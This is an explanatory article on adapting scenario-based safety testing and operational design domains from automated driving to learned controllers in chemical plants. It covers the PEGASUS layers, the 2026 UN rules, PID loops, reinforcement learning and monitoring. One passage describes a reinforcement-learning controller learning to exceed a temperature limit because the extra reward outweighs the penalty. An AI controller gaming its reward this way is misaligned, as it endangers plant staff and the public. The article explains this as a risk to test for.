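# Scenario-based safety testing from automated driving as a template for testing learned process controllers

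## How are automated driving systems tested with scenarios, and what would the method be applied to in a plant?

Scenario-based testing is a method for judging whether an automated driving system is safe enough to put on the road. An automated driving system consists of the sensors, software and actuators that do all of the driving for at least part of a journey. Its developers write down the traffic situations the vehicle may meet, turn each description into numbers, and run the system through many variants in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. They use the results as evidence in a written argument that the vehicle is safe. Much of the method came from German research in the 2010s. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for self-driving vehicles, which call for the same general kind of evidence from manufacturers.

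Chemical plants, water works and other utilities have a similar problem. Their controllers have traditionally followed rules that an engineer wrote and tuned. Researchers now also train controllers on plant data or in simulators, for example by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with a numerical reward. Nobody has specified what a learned controller will do in each condition, so its developers have to find out by trying it, and the conditions that matter most are the riskiest to try on a running plant. Scenario-based testing looks like an obvious method to borrow, but no standard or published study appears to apply the whole driving method to a process controller. Anyone who asks whether it would work there has to infer the answer by comparing the two fields.

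### Why test mileage was not enough

Makers of driver assistance systems have usually shown that their products are safe by driving them many kilometres. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, accept that practice for assistance systems but judge it uneconomic for higher levels of automation. With an assistance system, a human driver is still there to handle rare events. A system that does all the driving must handle them itself, and they take a very long time to occur on their own. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, use the field's existing term "approval trap" for the problem that demonstrating safety statistically takes more driving than any developer has the time or money for.

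Learned software makes it even harder to demonstrate safety through mileage. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, point out that fine-tuning a validated neural network changes its weights, so the earlier validation no longer holds. Developers who relied on mileage alone would have to start counting again from zero after each such change. Menzel and colleagues propose deliberately varying the driving situations instead of waiting for them to occur, and documenting where each one came from so that a reviewer can trace a test back to the reason for it.

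### One cut-in at three levels of detail

Scenario-based testing starts with the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions for which the developers designed the system, such as driving on motorways in daylight at less than 130 km/h. The ODD determines which situations need a test. For a system limited to motorways, the tests would include a car cutting in, but not a cyclist at a city junction, provided the system cannot switch on there.

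Menzel and colleagues then describe each situation at three levels, because its users need different things from the description. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, for safety experts who look for hazards at the start of a project. A logical scenario gives measurable parameters and the ranges over which the system must cope, for engineers who write technical requirements. A concrete scenario gives each parameter one exact value, so that the test can be run on a rig.

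Their example is a car following a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway on a curve. At the second level, "curve" becomes a radius, "lane" becomes a width, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. A logical scenario may also include a probability distribution for each parameter, based on how often each value occurs in real traffic, and conditions that link parameters. For example, an overtaking car has to be faster than the one it overtakes.

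The functional scenario for a cut-in is a one-sentence description: a car in the middle lane of a motorway moves into the left lane in front of the tested car. The logical scenario adds numerical ranges. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025), a paper on faster ways to search for dangerous cases, gives suitable ones. The tested car starts at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The other car starts 30 to 110 m ahead and travels at 20 to 30 m/s. It changes lane after a fixed delay, and the duration of the lane change is a third variable.

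A concrete scenario uses one value from each range, such as a gap of 40 m, a speed of 22 m/s for the other car and a specific lane-change time. The tested car then closes in at 8 m/s and, if neither car brakes, reaches the other car 5 seconds after the test starts. Part of that time passes before the lane change begins. At the most dangerous end of the ranges, 30 m and 20 m/s, the tested car has 3 seconds. At the opposite end, both cars drive at 30 m/s, 110 m apart, and never meet.

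*On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) puts the last two levels into symbols. Write $\psi_i$ for the $i$-th parameter, $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the ends of its range, and $x_i$ for a chosen value. The logical scenario $LS$ and a concrete scenario $CS$ are then

$$LS = \{(\psi_i, [a_i, b_i])\}, \qquad CS = \{(\psi_i, x_i)\} \ \text{ with } x_i \in [a_i, b_i].$$

The cut-in scenario in that paper includes another car in the left lane. In this notation, adding that car creates a new functional scenario rather than a new parameter value, because the car blocks an escape route and adds its own parameters.

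A tester can draw any number of concrete scenarios from one logical scenario. Varying the gap in steps of 1 m and the speed in steps of 0.5 m/s gives 81 × 21 = 1,701 combinations, even with the lane-change time fixed. Testers therefore choose one value from each group expected to behave alike, values at the edges of the ranges, and selected combinations. Menzel and colleagues describe this approach as systematic but say it lacks a way to tell how much testing gives meaningful coverage.

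Someone also has to choose the parameters, and that choice excludes some cases from testing. One of the cut-in models in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) is close to the one in UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane-keeping. Its three parameters are the tested car's initial forward speed and the other car's initial forward and sideways speeds. The other car keeps its forward speed constant throughout, and its sideways speed constant until it has moved over by 3.5 m. However finely the tester samples these parameters, the model can't produce a case in which the other driver cuts in and then brakes hard. In a plant, a logical scenario for a loss of cooling that varies only the size of the loss would likewise contain no case in which the cooling comes back halfway through.

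Menzel and colleagues require two additions before a concrete scenario becomes a test: the behaviour expected of the system and the equipment for the run. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) argue in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* that an ODD does not supply the expected behaviour, because it defines where a system may operate but not what the system must be able to do there. They propose 21 behaviours, including the response to a cut-in, and tie each to conditions and measurable criteria. For example, a lane change becomes a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of 2 seconds. They offer the list as an illustration, not as a standard.

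In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), for example, the driving software Autoware.Universe passed its cut-in test by completing 108 runs, in three rounds of 36, without a collision. A separate grade measured caution, partly by the time to collision, which is the number of seconds left before impact if both vehicles hold their speed. Of the 108 runs, 98 were graded "ultra-conservative" and only two "aggressive". Both aggressive runs began with the vehicles already overlapping lengthwise, by 13 cm and 6 cm, so the starting position probably accounts for much of the poor grade.

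The result is good but limited. Even if the 108 runs had been independent random draws from real cut-ins, a system with a true collision rate of nearly 3% would complete them all without a collision one time in twenty.

### The six layers of PEGASUS

Gaps and speeds leave out most of a car's surroundings. PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway automation, sorted these surroundings into six layers. The table shows the motorway version, and its right-hand column gives invented entries for the cut-in.

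| Layer | What it holds | For the cut-in, for example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Street | Geometry and topology of the road, surface quality, edges | Three straight lanes with a worn surface |
| 2. Traffic infrastructure | Signs, markings, other guidance | Broken lane lines, a 120 km/h limit |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks | Yellow markings that contradict the white ones |
| 4. Movable objects | Traffic participants, their manoeuvres and interactions | The car that cuts in, and a lorry behind it |
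| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, time of day | Rain at dusk |
| 6. Digital information | Map data, radio messages between vehicles and infrastructure | A map with an outdated speed limit |

A scene is a snapshot of all this, and a scenario is how the scene develops over time. Scholtes and colleagues trace the model back to a four-layer version in a doctoral thesis. Later work added a fifth and a sixth layer, and moved objects between layers often enough to cause confusion. Their version extends the model to cities, with permanent signs and markings in layer 1 and roadside structures such as buildings, vegetation and street lamps in layer 2. They also settle borderline cases. For example, a tree belongs to layer 4 while it is falling and to layer 3 once it lies across the road.

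The six layers let testers leave out whatever a test doesn't need. Software that plans a path needs the road, the traffic guidance and the moving objects, but not the weather. Software that interprets camera images also needs the weather and the buildings. The layers describe only what is physically there, not goals or expected behaviour, so the same description can be used to test any vehicle. Shinde and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still derive their behaviours from the six layers and call the model the most widely adopted of its kind.

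### From test runs to a safety case

Ullrich and colleagues argue for starting in simulation, where data are easy to produce and reuse and dangerous situations hurt nobody. However, differences between the simulator and the real world can undermine every result. They therefore want testing to move gradually into the real world, with engineers correcting both the simulator and the driving system along the way. On a closed track, engineers can test a real vehicle against a staged cut-in at a known speed and distance, and public roads add situations that nobody staged.

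The safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use under stated conditions. A claim such as "the system handles cut-ins throughout its ODD" might rest on several thousand simulated runs, track runs that agree with the simulated ones, and traffic data showing that the parameter ranges match real cut-ins. A reviewer can challenge each piece of evidence separately. The hardest part of the argument concerns situations missing from the scenario list. The standard ISO 21448 addresses this problem for vehicles in which nothing has broken.

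### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which have the same technical content. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) explains that two regulations were needed because they fall under two older treaties whose memberships only partly overlap. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that regulations under the 1958 Agreement bind the countries that apply them, and a vehicle approved in one of those countries can be sold in the others. Regulations under the 1998 Agreement, whose parties include the United States, Canada and China, are harmonised technical standards that each country must write into its own law before they become binding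 there.

Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 Agreement object. They have six months to do so under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, so the wait of "roughly one month" given in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* is wrong for this regulation. The global technical regulation has been in the 1998 Agreement's registry since the day of the vote, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The US road safety agency described the next step in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Each party starts a national process to adopt all or part of the text, and gives written notice if it concludes that it cannot.

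A traditional vehicle rule prescribes a test and a limit, such as a stopping distance from a given speed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that these rules depend more on a safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The safety management system is the manufacturer's own organisation for finding and controlling risks over the life of the product, and auditors examine it. The manufacturer has to show by simulation, track tests and road tests that the system meets the benchmark of a "competent and careful human driver" across its ODD. The test environments, including simulators, must also meet credibility criteria. After sale, the manufacturer has to report critical events and submit safety data every year. In the University of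 Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, whose group at Warwick contributed research to the text, named the safety case and the learning from deployment as its key features and as a departure from earlier vehicle regulation.

China has drafted a mandatory national standard that covers the same subjects as the UN rules but adds a uniform set of test scenarios, rather than leaving the choice to the manufacturer. The draft was awaiting approval in June, as Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reported. A common set makes products comparable and gives the authority something definite to check, but developers can also tune their systems to those scenarios. Under the UN rules, it is still unsettled what evidence will satisfy an authority. A guidance document on this may come up for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs'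 *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Sandhu and colleagues read one assumption in the framework as ruling out software that keeps learning in the vehicle and changes how it drives. The same reasoning applies to plants. If a process controller retrains every night on the day's plant data, the controller running on Friday differs from the one tested on Monday.

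### Loops, upsets and trips

The basic unit of plant control is the loop. A sensor measures something, such as the temperature in a reactor. A controller compares the reading with a target, the setpoint, and an actuator, usually a valve, changes a flow so as to bring the two together. Most controllers in the chemical industry are of one simple type, as Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, note: the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and differential terms. At each time step $k$ it computes

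$$u_k = u_{ss} + K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum e_k\, \Delta t + K_D\, \dot{e}_k .$$

Here $u_k$ is the output, for example the opening of a cooling valve, and $u_{ss}$ is the output that would hold the plant steady at its target. The error $e_k$ is the measured value minus the setpoint, $\dot{e}_k$ is its rate of change, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step. An engineer tunes the three gains $K$.

Suppose the reactor is 2 °C too hot and $K_P$ is 5 percentage points of valve opening per degree. The first correction opens the cooling valve by 10 points. If the error stays at 2 °C for a minute and $K_I$ is 0.02 points per degree per second, the second correction adds another 2.4 points and keeps growing until the error is gone. The third correction responds to how fast the error changes, and most chemical loops leave it out.

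Some plant controllers already send setpoints to other controllers, an arrangement called cascade control. Many reactors, for example, sit inside a jacket through which a heating or cooling liquid flows. A slow outer loop measures the reactor temperature and sends a setpoint for the jacket temperature to a fast inner loop, which moves the valve.

Together the loops make up the basic process control system, the ordinary layer that keeps flows, levels, temperatures and pressures at their targets. Its weakness is that the formula above contains a target but no limit, such as the temperature at which the reactor becomes dangerous. Brandner and Lucia observe that engineers can take such limits into account only indirectly, through the tuning.

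Plants therefore have a second layer, the safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves. Suppose a cooling-water pump fails while the reaction gives off heat. This is an upset, a departure from normal operation that ordinary control may not correct. The temperature rises, and the basic system soon opens the cooling valve fully. If too little water is available, the loop can't add any more cooling. An alarm calls an operator. If the temperature still rises past a fixed limit, the safety instrumented system detects this with its own sensor and shuts off the feed to the reactor, regardless of what the ordinary controller is doing. Engineers call this automatic protective shutdown a trip.

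Emergency braking in a car loosely resembles a trip in a plant, and a halt on the hard shoulder loosely resembles a unit that has shut down. But protection is usually separated from control much more strictly in a plant, where the protective layer shares as little as possible with the controller it guards against. Such layers also predate learned controllers and do not depend on how the controller acquired its behaviour.

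### What a learned controller moves

In reinforcement learning, software called an agent receives the current state of the process, chooses an action, and then receives the next state and a number, the reward, that scores the step. Over many repetitions, an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to raise the expected total reward. The policy is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning is difficult to apply in chemical plants for two reasons. First, it needs far more data than experiments on a plant can supply, and detailed simulators are often too slow to provide the rest. Second, a process has limits that must not be exceeded, but Brandner and Lucia report that in practice most methods express these limits as penalties in the reward. A controller trained this way can learn to exceed a temperature limit if running hotter for a minute adds more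 reward than the penalty subtracts.

In the most direct design, the agent sets the valve position, doing the work of both the PID controllers and the engineer who tuned them. This design gives the agent the most freedom and the most opportunities for error, because it makes a new decision at every time step.

Brandner and Lucia took a different approach for batch processes, which make a product in separate runs from filling to emptying. They write that most such plants still follow a recipe that experts worked out by hand, with PID controllers to carry it out. In their example, the recipe for a tank starts the feed pump at a certain rate, waits until the level reaches a certain height, stops the pump and waits for a certain time, then opens the outlet valve by a certain percentage and waits until the level falls below a certain mark. The experts fix the order of the steps, and the agent supplies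 the five numbers. It also supplies the setpoints and gains of the PID controllers, and it can revise all of these as the state of the process changes. The agent therefore makes few decisions per batch, which they think makes it easier to train and to keep within hard limits. Operators can also read the result because it looks like the recipes they already know.

They tried this on a simulated industrial polymerisation reactor with strongly nonlinear behaviour and several hard limits, and report that it can approach the performance of an optimal controller. This simulated result does not establish that the method has run a plant, or that it would handle an upset that the simulator leaves out.

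The difference between these designs matters a good deal to a tester. A controller that only changes setpoints leaves the PID loops in place beneath it. If it fails, the loops keep holding the last setpoints they received, and an engineer can limit it in advance by putting an upper and a lower bound on each setpoint. A controller that moves valves has no such layer beneath it, so the next protection against its mistakes may be an alarm or a trip.

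The line between controllers that only change setpoints and those that do more is not always clear. One of the five numbers in the tank recipe is a valve opening. An agent that retunes gains, as Brandner and Lucia's does, interferes with the loops that would otherwise steady it, since too high a gain can make a stable loop swing back and forth. A claim that a controller only changes setpoints therefore needs checking against the list of its outputs.

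The plant equivalent of the tested car depends on the controller's design. If the controller moves valves, the test covers the controller and the equipment it acts on. If it changes setpoints, the controller and the loops have to go through the scenarios together, because its decisions reach the process only through the loops, and a setpoint that looks harmless can still drive a valve to the end of its travel. It is harder to decide whether the test should also include the trips, since a trip can prevent an accident and still be the result of bad control.

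Four parts of the driving method need a counterpart in the plant. The first is the operational design domain, which would have to state the feeds, loads, equipment and weather the developers designed the controller for. The second is a scenario database, which would hold the upsets with their parameters, their sources and how often they occur. The third is coverage, which would be the share of those conditions and upsets that the tests have exercised. The fourth is the argument about unknown hazardous scenarios, which are upsets that would lead to harm but are missing from the database.

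## Can a process controller be given an operational design domain?

An operational design domain is a list of conditions, so it can be used for systems other than cars. Engineers have already adapted the concept to aircraft, ships, trains and walking robots, and a chemical engineer could write one for a process controller. Determining whether a running plant is still within those conditions is much harder.

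### The definition for road vehicles

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, also provides the usual definition of an ODD as the conditions a system is designed for. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, notes that these conditions can include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and kinds of road or traffic that must be present or absent. The definition depends on what the developers intended, so a car that happens to cope with snow does not have snow in its ODD unless they designed it for it.

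ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sorts the conditions into three groups. Scenery covers everything that stays in place, such as lanes, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle itself. The vehicle's internal condition appears only in a non-binding annex.

ISO also distinguishes the ODD from two related domains. The target operational domain is the set of conditions in the place where a system will work, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around it now. If the target domain is wider than the ODD, the system needs further safety measures, including a fallback for when it leaves its ODD. This distinction would be useful in a plant. A water company's tender could list the river temperatures and raw-water qualities at its works, and the supplier could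 state which of them it designed the controller for. Someone would then have to plan another way of running the works in the remaining conditions.

The ODD also affects what counts as a good test result. A scenario can lie inside the domain, at its boundary or outside it. ISO calls for tests outside the domain as well, to make sure that nobody can misuse the system there. For a process controller, such a test would check that the controller hands over or refuses to start, and its control performance would not matter. ISO 34503 does not cover requirements for monitoring the conditions, and monitoring them is the harder problem in a plant.

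### What aviation, shipping and rail changed

The road categories don't fit a plant without changes. *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2024) notes that these categories leave out robots in industrial environments, and proposes a general division into natural and man-made surroundings. Each half has classes for things that move, things that stay put, and interference. A plant would fall mostly into the man-made half, but none of the classes is an obvious place for feedstock, which is often the most important operating condition for a chemical reactor.

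Aviation is a better starting point because it separates the domain of the whole system from that of its learned part. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains the terms used by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA calls the conditions for the whole system its operational domain, which is roughly what the car industry means by an ODD, and keeps the term ODD for the component that contains the learned model. The component's domain has to be more detailed because developers use it to decide which training data to collect and to check whether the data are complete.

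*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a component's specified domain differs from both its model's domain and the domain in actual operation. The learned component, used for take-off, is specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few data on take-offs below sea level to train the model inside the component, so the model's domain starts at sea level. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Unless the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, the domain in actual operation extends to Mach 0.5 and the specification lacks a requirement for the higher speeds.

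The same nesting would suit a plant. Suppose it runs at anything from 60% to 110% of its design rate, but its records contain almost nothing below 80%. The whole control system could keep the full range as its domain, while the trained network is limited to 80–110%. Ordinary PID loops would have to take over below 80%. Kaakai and colleagues also include a separate group of parameters for system health, alongside the environmental and operational groups. The health parameters define whether the system must cope with wear, failed sensors or a failed actuator. A plant needs this group too, because it often runs for weeks with a fault.

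Research on autonomous ships has extended the idea of an operational design domain (ODD) to include human operators. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, observe that guidelines tie the approval of an autonomous ship to its particular operations and geographic area, so a ship that moves elsewhere or changes owner may need a costly new approval. An ODD would be more portable, but it leaves out what the crew or remote operators have to do. The paper's operational envelope therefore combines the operating conditions with the corresponding operator control modes. Louhichi and Sassi (2023), in *New definition and specification of Operational Design Condition for autonomous railway system*, summarise the envelope as containing the states in which people, automation or both together can keep full control, with fallback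 beginning where they no longer can.

Fjortoft and Rødseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, require the interface to give people enough time to understand the situation before they act. In a control room, an entry such as "one cooling pump out of service" might belong to the domain only if an operator is at the panel and can take over within ten minutes, a condition that a plain ODD does not provide for.

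Louhichi and Sassi similarly extend the ODD for trains to include the capabilities of the system and of the people. They also adopt the idea of a restricted domain that shrinks during operation when equipment degrades, while the written ODD stays the same.

### Limits that plants already keep

Plants already have several sets of written limits, and an engineer may reasonably ask whether they amount to an ODD. Safe operating limits are upper and lower values for temperatures, pressures, flows or compositions. The US rule on process safety management requires plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to document these limits and the consequences of exceeding them. Integrity operating windows are limits on process variables that affect how fast equipment corrodes, cracks or weakens. API RP 584, a recommended practice of the American Petroleum Institute, grades them by how urgently someone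 must respond. Alarm limits lie inside the safe limits and leave an operator time to act. For example, if a reactor's outlet has an alarm at 255 °C and a trip at 270 °C, an upset that heats it by 1 °C a minute gives the operator 15 minutes between the alarm and the trip.

These limits mostly bound the state of the process, whereas an ODD mostly bounds the conditions in which the controller has to work. A reactor can be at 240 °C and within every limit while its feed contains an impurity absent from the training data. The controller is then outside its domain, though no alarm has sounded. Conversely, a cooling pump can fail and the temperature can climb to 258 °C, setting off an alarm. If the developers designed the controller to handle the loss of one pump, it is still inside its domain, and the alarm means only that the process has become harder to control.

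Reusing the state limits as the ODD would also leave the tests supporting only the circular claim that the controller keeps the temperature safe as long as the temperature is safe. A tester needs to know which feeds, loads and failures the controller can handle without driving the temperature past its limit, and a temperature range doesn't specify these.

The two kinds of limit overlap. Some integrity windows cover contaminants in the feed, such as sulphur in crude oil, and ISO's dynamic elements include the vehicle itself. In Kaakai and colleagues' example, the aircraft's domain consists entirely of its own speed and altitude. Still, it helps to keep two lists, because a controller can have two different regions of operation. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, distinguishes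 the safe region, where the system stays safe, from the effective region, where specifications and tests have shown that the learned system works. Normal operation should lie inside both. A well-run plant has already documented the safe region, but it has no equivalent document for the effective region of a learned controller. An ODD could serve as that document.

### A domain for a reactor and a column

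A learned controller might run a small plant with a reactor and a distillation column. Liquid feed passes over a bed of catalyst in the reactor, where the reaction heats it from 200 °C to about 240 °C. The column then separates the product by boiling, and cooling water condenses the vapour at the top. The table below gives a possible domain for this controller, using invented values. Its layout is based on that of Werner and colleagues, who add columns for the data's distribution and source sensor to the tabular format of ISO 34503.

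| Condition | Included in the domain | In the training data | Known while running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed rate | 80–110% of design | Mostly 90–105% | Measured online |
| Feed composition: reactant | 88–96% by mass | Mostly 91–94% | Inferred between laboratory samples, one every 8 hours |
| Feed composition: catalyst poison | Below 2 parts per million | Never above 1 | Unknown between weekly samples |
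| Catalyst activity | 60–100% of fresh catalyst | Mostly above 75% | Inferred from the temperature rise in the reactor |
| Cooling-water temperature | 5–30 °C | Below 22 °C for 95% of the time | Measured online |
| Equipment in service | Both cooling-water pumps, or one with an operator at the panel | One pump for 40 hours in total | Pumps measured online; hand-operated valves unknown |
| Operating mode | Steady production and planned rate changes, but not start-up or shutdown | Steady production, few rate changes | Read online, if operators have set it correctly |
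| Sensor health | No failed sensors; temperatures within 1 °C of the true value | No labelled faults | Dead sensors detected online; slow drift unknown |

Ranges alone make this domain too large. In Werner and colleagues' format, including a range means including every combination of it with the other included ranges. The table therefore includes a feed rate of 110% with cooling water at 30 °C, and the plant may be unable to run that way. Suppose the vapour condenses at 80 °C, the condenser's capacity is proportional to the difference between that and the water temperature $T$, and at 20 °C it can handle 115% of the design feed rate. The highest feed rate $F$, in per cent of design, is then

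$$F_{\max} = 115 \times \frac{80 - T}{60}.$$

At 30 °C this gives about 96%. At higher rates some vapour stays uncondensed and the pressure in the column rises, whatever the controller does. The domain therefore needs this inequality as an additional entry, and ISO 34503 allows such conditional statements. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) regard such relations as the hard part of writing an ODD, because many of them are almost impossible to define in advance. The task is somewhat easier for a plant, because heat and mass balances supply many of the relations.

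Conditions missing from the table cause a different problem. As Werner and colleagues read the format, an unlisted attribute is assumed to have no effect, and the developers have to check that assumption. The table omits deposits in the condenser, for example. At a water temperature of 25 °C, the formula permits a feed rate of 105%, but if deposits have cut the capacity by 15%, the true maximum is about 90%. A plant running at 100% would then exceed its physical limit while still being inside the domain as written. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data like this, which lie inside the listed ranges but would have fallen outside if the list had included one more parameter.

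### The controller can move the plant towards the edge

A process controller has more influence over its operating conditions than an automated car does. A car can leave its domain, for example by turning off the motorway, but it can't change the weather. Suppose a controller learns that running the reactor a little hotter yields more product. If heat also ages the catalyst, its activity will fall to the 60% limit months earlier than it would have under the old controller. The influence is even more direct if the plant returns unreacted material from the column to the reactor, because a column setting then changes the composition of the reactor's feed, which the table treats as an outside condition.

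The controller can also move the plant back towards the middle of the domain. On a hot afternoon with the water at 30 °C, cutting the feed rate from 105% to 95% brings the plant back below the condenser's limit. So a test has to establish both how the controller performs at fixed points in the domain and whether it keeps the plant within the domain.

Research on walking robots supplies a definition that builds this in. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, define an ODD as a set of states with a property that tests can check: every run of a given length that starts in the set stays in the set and never reaches a failure, such as a fall. Because absolute proof is out of reach, they settle for an "almost safe" set. The tester divides the set into small neighbourhoods, draws starting points at random and counts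 the runs that stay inside without failing. For a tolerated failure probability $\varepsilon$ and a confidence of $1-\beta$, the number of runs in an unbroken series must be at least

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln (1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and 95% confidence, that takes 299 runs. If even one run leaves the set, the tester has to revise the set and start a new series.

Their results show that a controller can fail under conditions that lie between two sets of conditions it handles well. One robot withstood repeated pushes for at least 100 trials while stepping backwards at 0.2 m/s, stepping on the spot and walking forwards at 0.4 m/s, but at 0.2 m/s forwards it fell in two trials out of five. In another test it survived a sideways push from the left for 100 trials, but fell in five out of ten when the same push came from the right. A legged robot makes and breaks contact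 with the ground at every step, so its behaviour changes more abruptly than that of most reactors. But a learned controller can introduce irregularities into a smooth process, and a table of ranges cannot show a region of failure inside a range.

For a plant, the definition depends heavily on the length of the run. A controller can keep the plant inside the set for every simulated eight-hour shift and still wear out the catalyst within months, a slow drift that short runs don't reveal.

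### Leaving the domain unnoticed

The fallback in the driving method depends on detection. Under University of York assurance guidance, a vehicle should detect when its defined conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by using its own fallback. A car has imperfect cameras for this, but the plant has no instruments for several of the conditions in the table.

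For example, the laboratory receives a sample of the feed every 8 hours and needs, say, 2 hours to measure its reactant content. If a new delivery changes the feed just after a sample is taken, the controller may run outside its domain for up to 10 hours before anyone knows. For the catalyst poison, the delay could be a week, and by then the damage may be permanent.

Inference shortens the delay but can be wrong. Suppose the temperature rise in the reactor is 40 °C with fresh catalyst and falls in proportion to activity. At a true activity of 55% the rise is 22 °C, and the plant is outside its domain. If the outlet thermometer has drifted upwards by 4 °C, the controller calculates a rise of 26 °C and infers an activity of 65%, comfortably inside the domain. A richer feed would have the same effect by increasing the actual temperature rise. The temperature rise alone can't distinguish between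 a loss of catalyst activity, a change of feed and a faulty thermometer. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that some ODD parameters can only be inferred, but still want them in the specification and the dataset. That is sensible for training, but it does not give the running system a way to detect that it has left its domain.

Adelard suggests two solutions that would work in a plant. Developers can narrow the domain to one that instruments can check. In the example, a 4 °C drift amounts to ten percentage points of activity, so the controller would have to stop at an inferred 70% to be sure that true activity is at least 60%. The plant would then have to replace its catalyst earlier. Alternatively, engineers can change the surroundings to keep them within the domain, as in Adelard's example of extra lighting for a camera system. In a plant, a large feed tank that blends several deliveries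 would smooth out composition and leave time for a laboratory result before the feed reaches the reactor.

A third approach is to measure how closely the present conditions resemble recorded ones. Christensen and colleagues place a bell-shaped function around each recorded operating point $x_i$. In the simple version that treats the parameters separately, the similarity of a new point $x$ to that record is

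$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \frac{(x_j - x_{ij})^2}{\sigma_{ij}^2}\Big),$$

where $j$ runs over the parameters and $\sigma_{ij}$ sets the width in each direction. The overall score combines all $N$ records:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big).$$

If two records have similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 and all others are negligible, the score is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The point counts as inside if its score reaches a threshold set using held-out records. If the data include points known to be outside, the method narrows the curves until those points score low enough.

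This picks up relations between parameters that nobody wrote down. If the plant has never run at 110% with warm water, that combination gets a low score without any condenser formula. But the score depends on the quantities in the records, so if nobody logged the deposits in the condenser, a fouled condenser looks the same as a clean one. The records also show which conditions the plant has run in, but they can't establish where a new controller will run it well.

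Adelard advises against depending heavily on monitors of this general kind, because detecting inputs unlike the training data is still a research problem, and a monitor that relies on the training data inherits many of the weaknesses of the model it monitors. It also advises examining in the hazard analysis what happens when these monitors fail. For a plant, this is a strong argument for fallbacks that act on the process itself, since a trip on high temperature works even if no one has noticed that the feed changed.

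### How often conditions occur

Traditional control software has to work throughout its specified range, however rarely a condition occurs. A learned model usually performs best in the conditions that were common in its training data. Adelard concludes that the operating environment of such a system must include the distribution of its inputs as well as their limits. EASA's component ODD has the same requirement. The statistical reason, according to Werner and colleagues, is that any estimate of a model's performance on new data assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the old.

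Suppose the controller lets the product go off specification for 1 hour in 1,000 when the cooling water is below 22 °C, and for 20 hours in 1,000 when it is warmer. If the water is warmer 5% of the time, as in the training data, the average is 1.95 hours in 1,000. If the controller is moved to a sister plant on a warmer river, where the water is above 22 °C for 40% of the time but never above 30 °C, the average rises to 8.6 hours in 1,000, more than four times as high. All conditions are still within the domain's limits, so a monitor that checks only those limits would report no problem.

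Adding a distribution to the domain raises the question of which one to use, because the best distribution for training may differ from the real one. Ordinary records contain few faults, and Adelard suggests adding more examples of rare events where a failure would be dangerous, such as leaks for a leak detection system. It also describes a trade-off between narrowly focused data, which can improve performance in familiar conditions, and broader data, which can make the model more robust when conditions shift. A plant domain would therefore need to record how often each condition occurred in training and how often it is likely to occur in service. The expected frequency in service also determines how to weigh the results when measuring coverage of the domain.

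Christensen and colleagues' similarity score doesn't show how often a plant operates in each condition. They merge nearly identical records before building the score, and the number of visits to a condition doesn't affect the shape of the domain. This keeps thousands of near-identical hours from outweighing the rest of the plant's data, but an engineer who uses the score needs to check frequencies separately.

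### The domain that a model has actually learned

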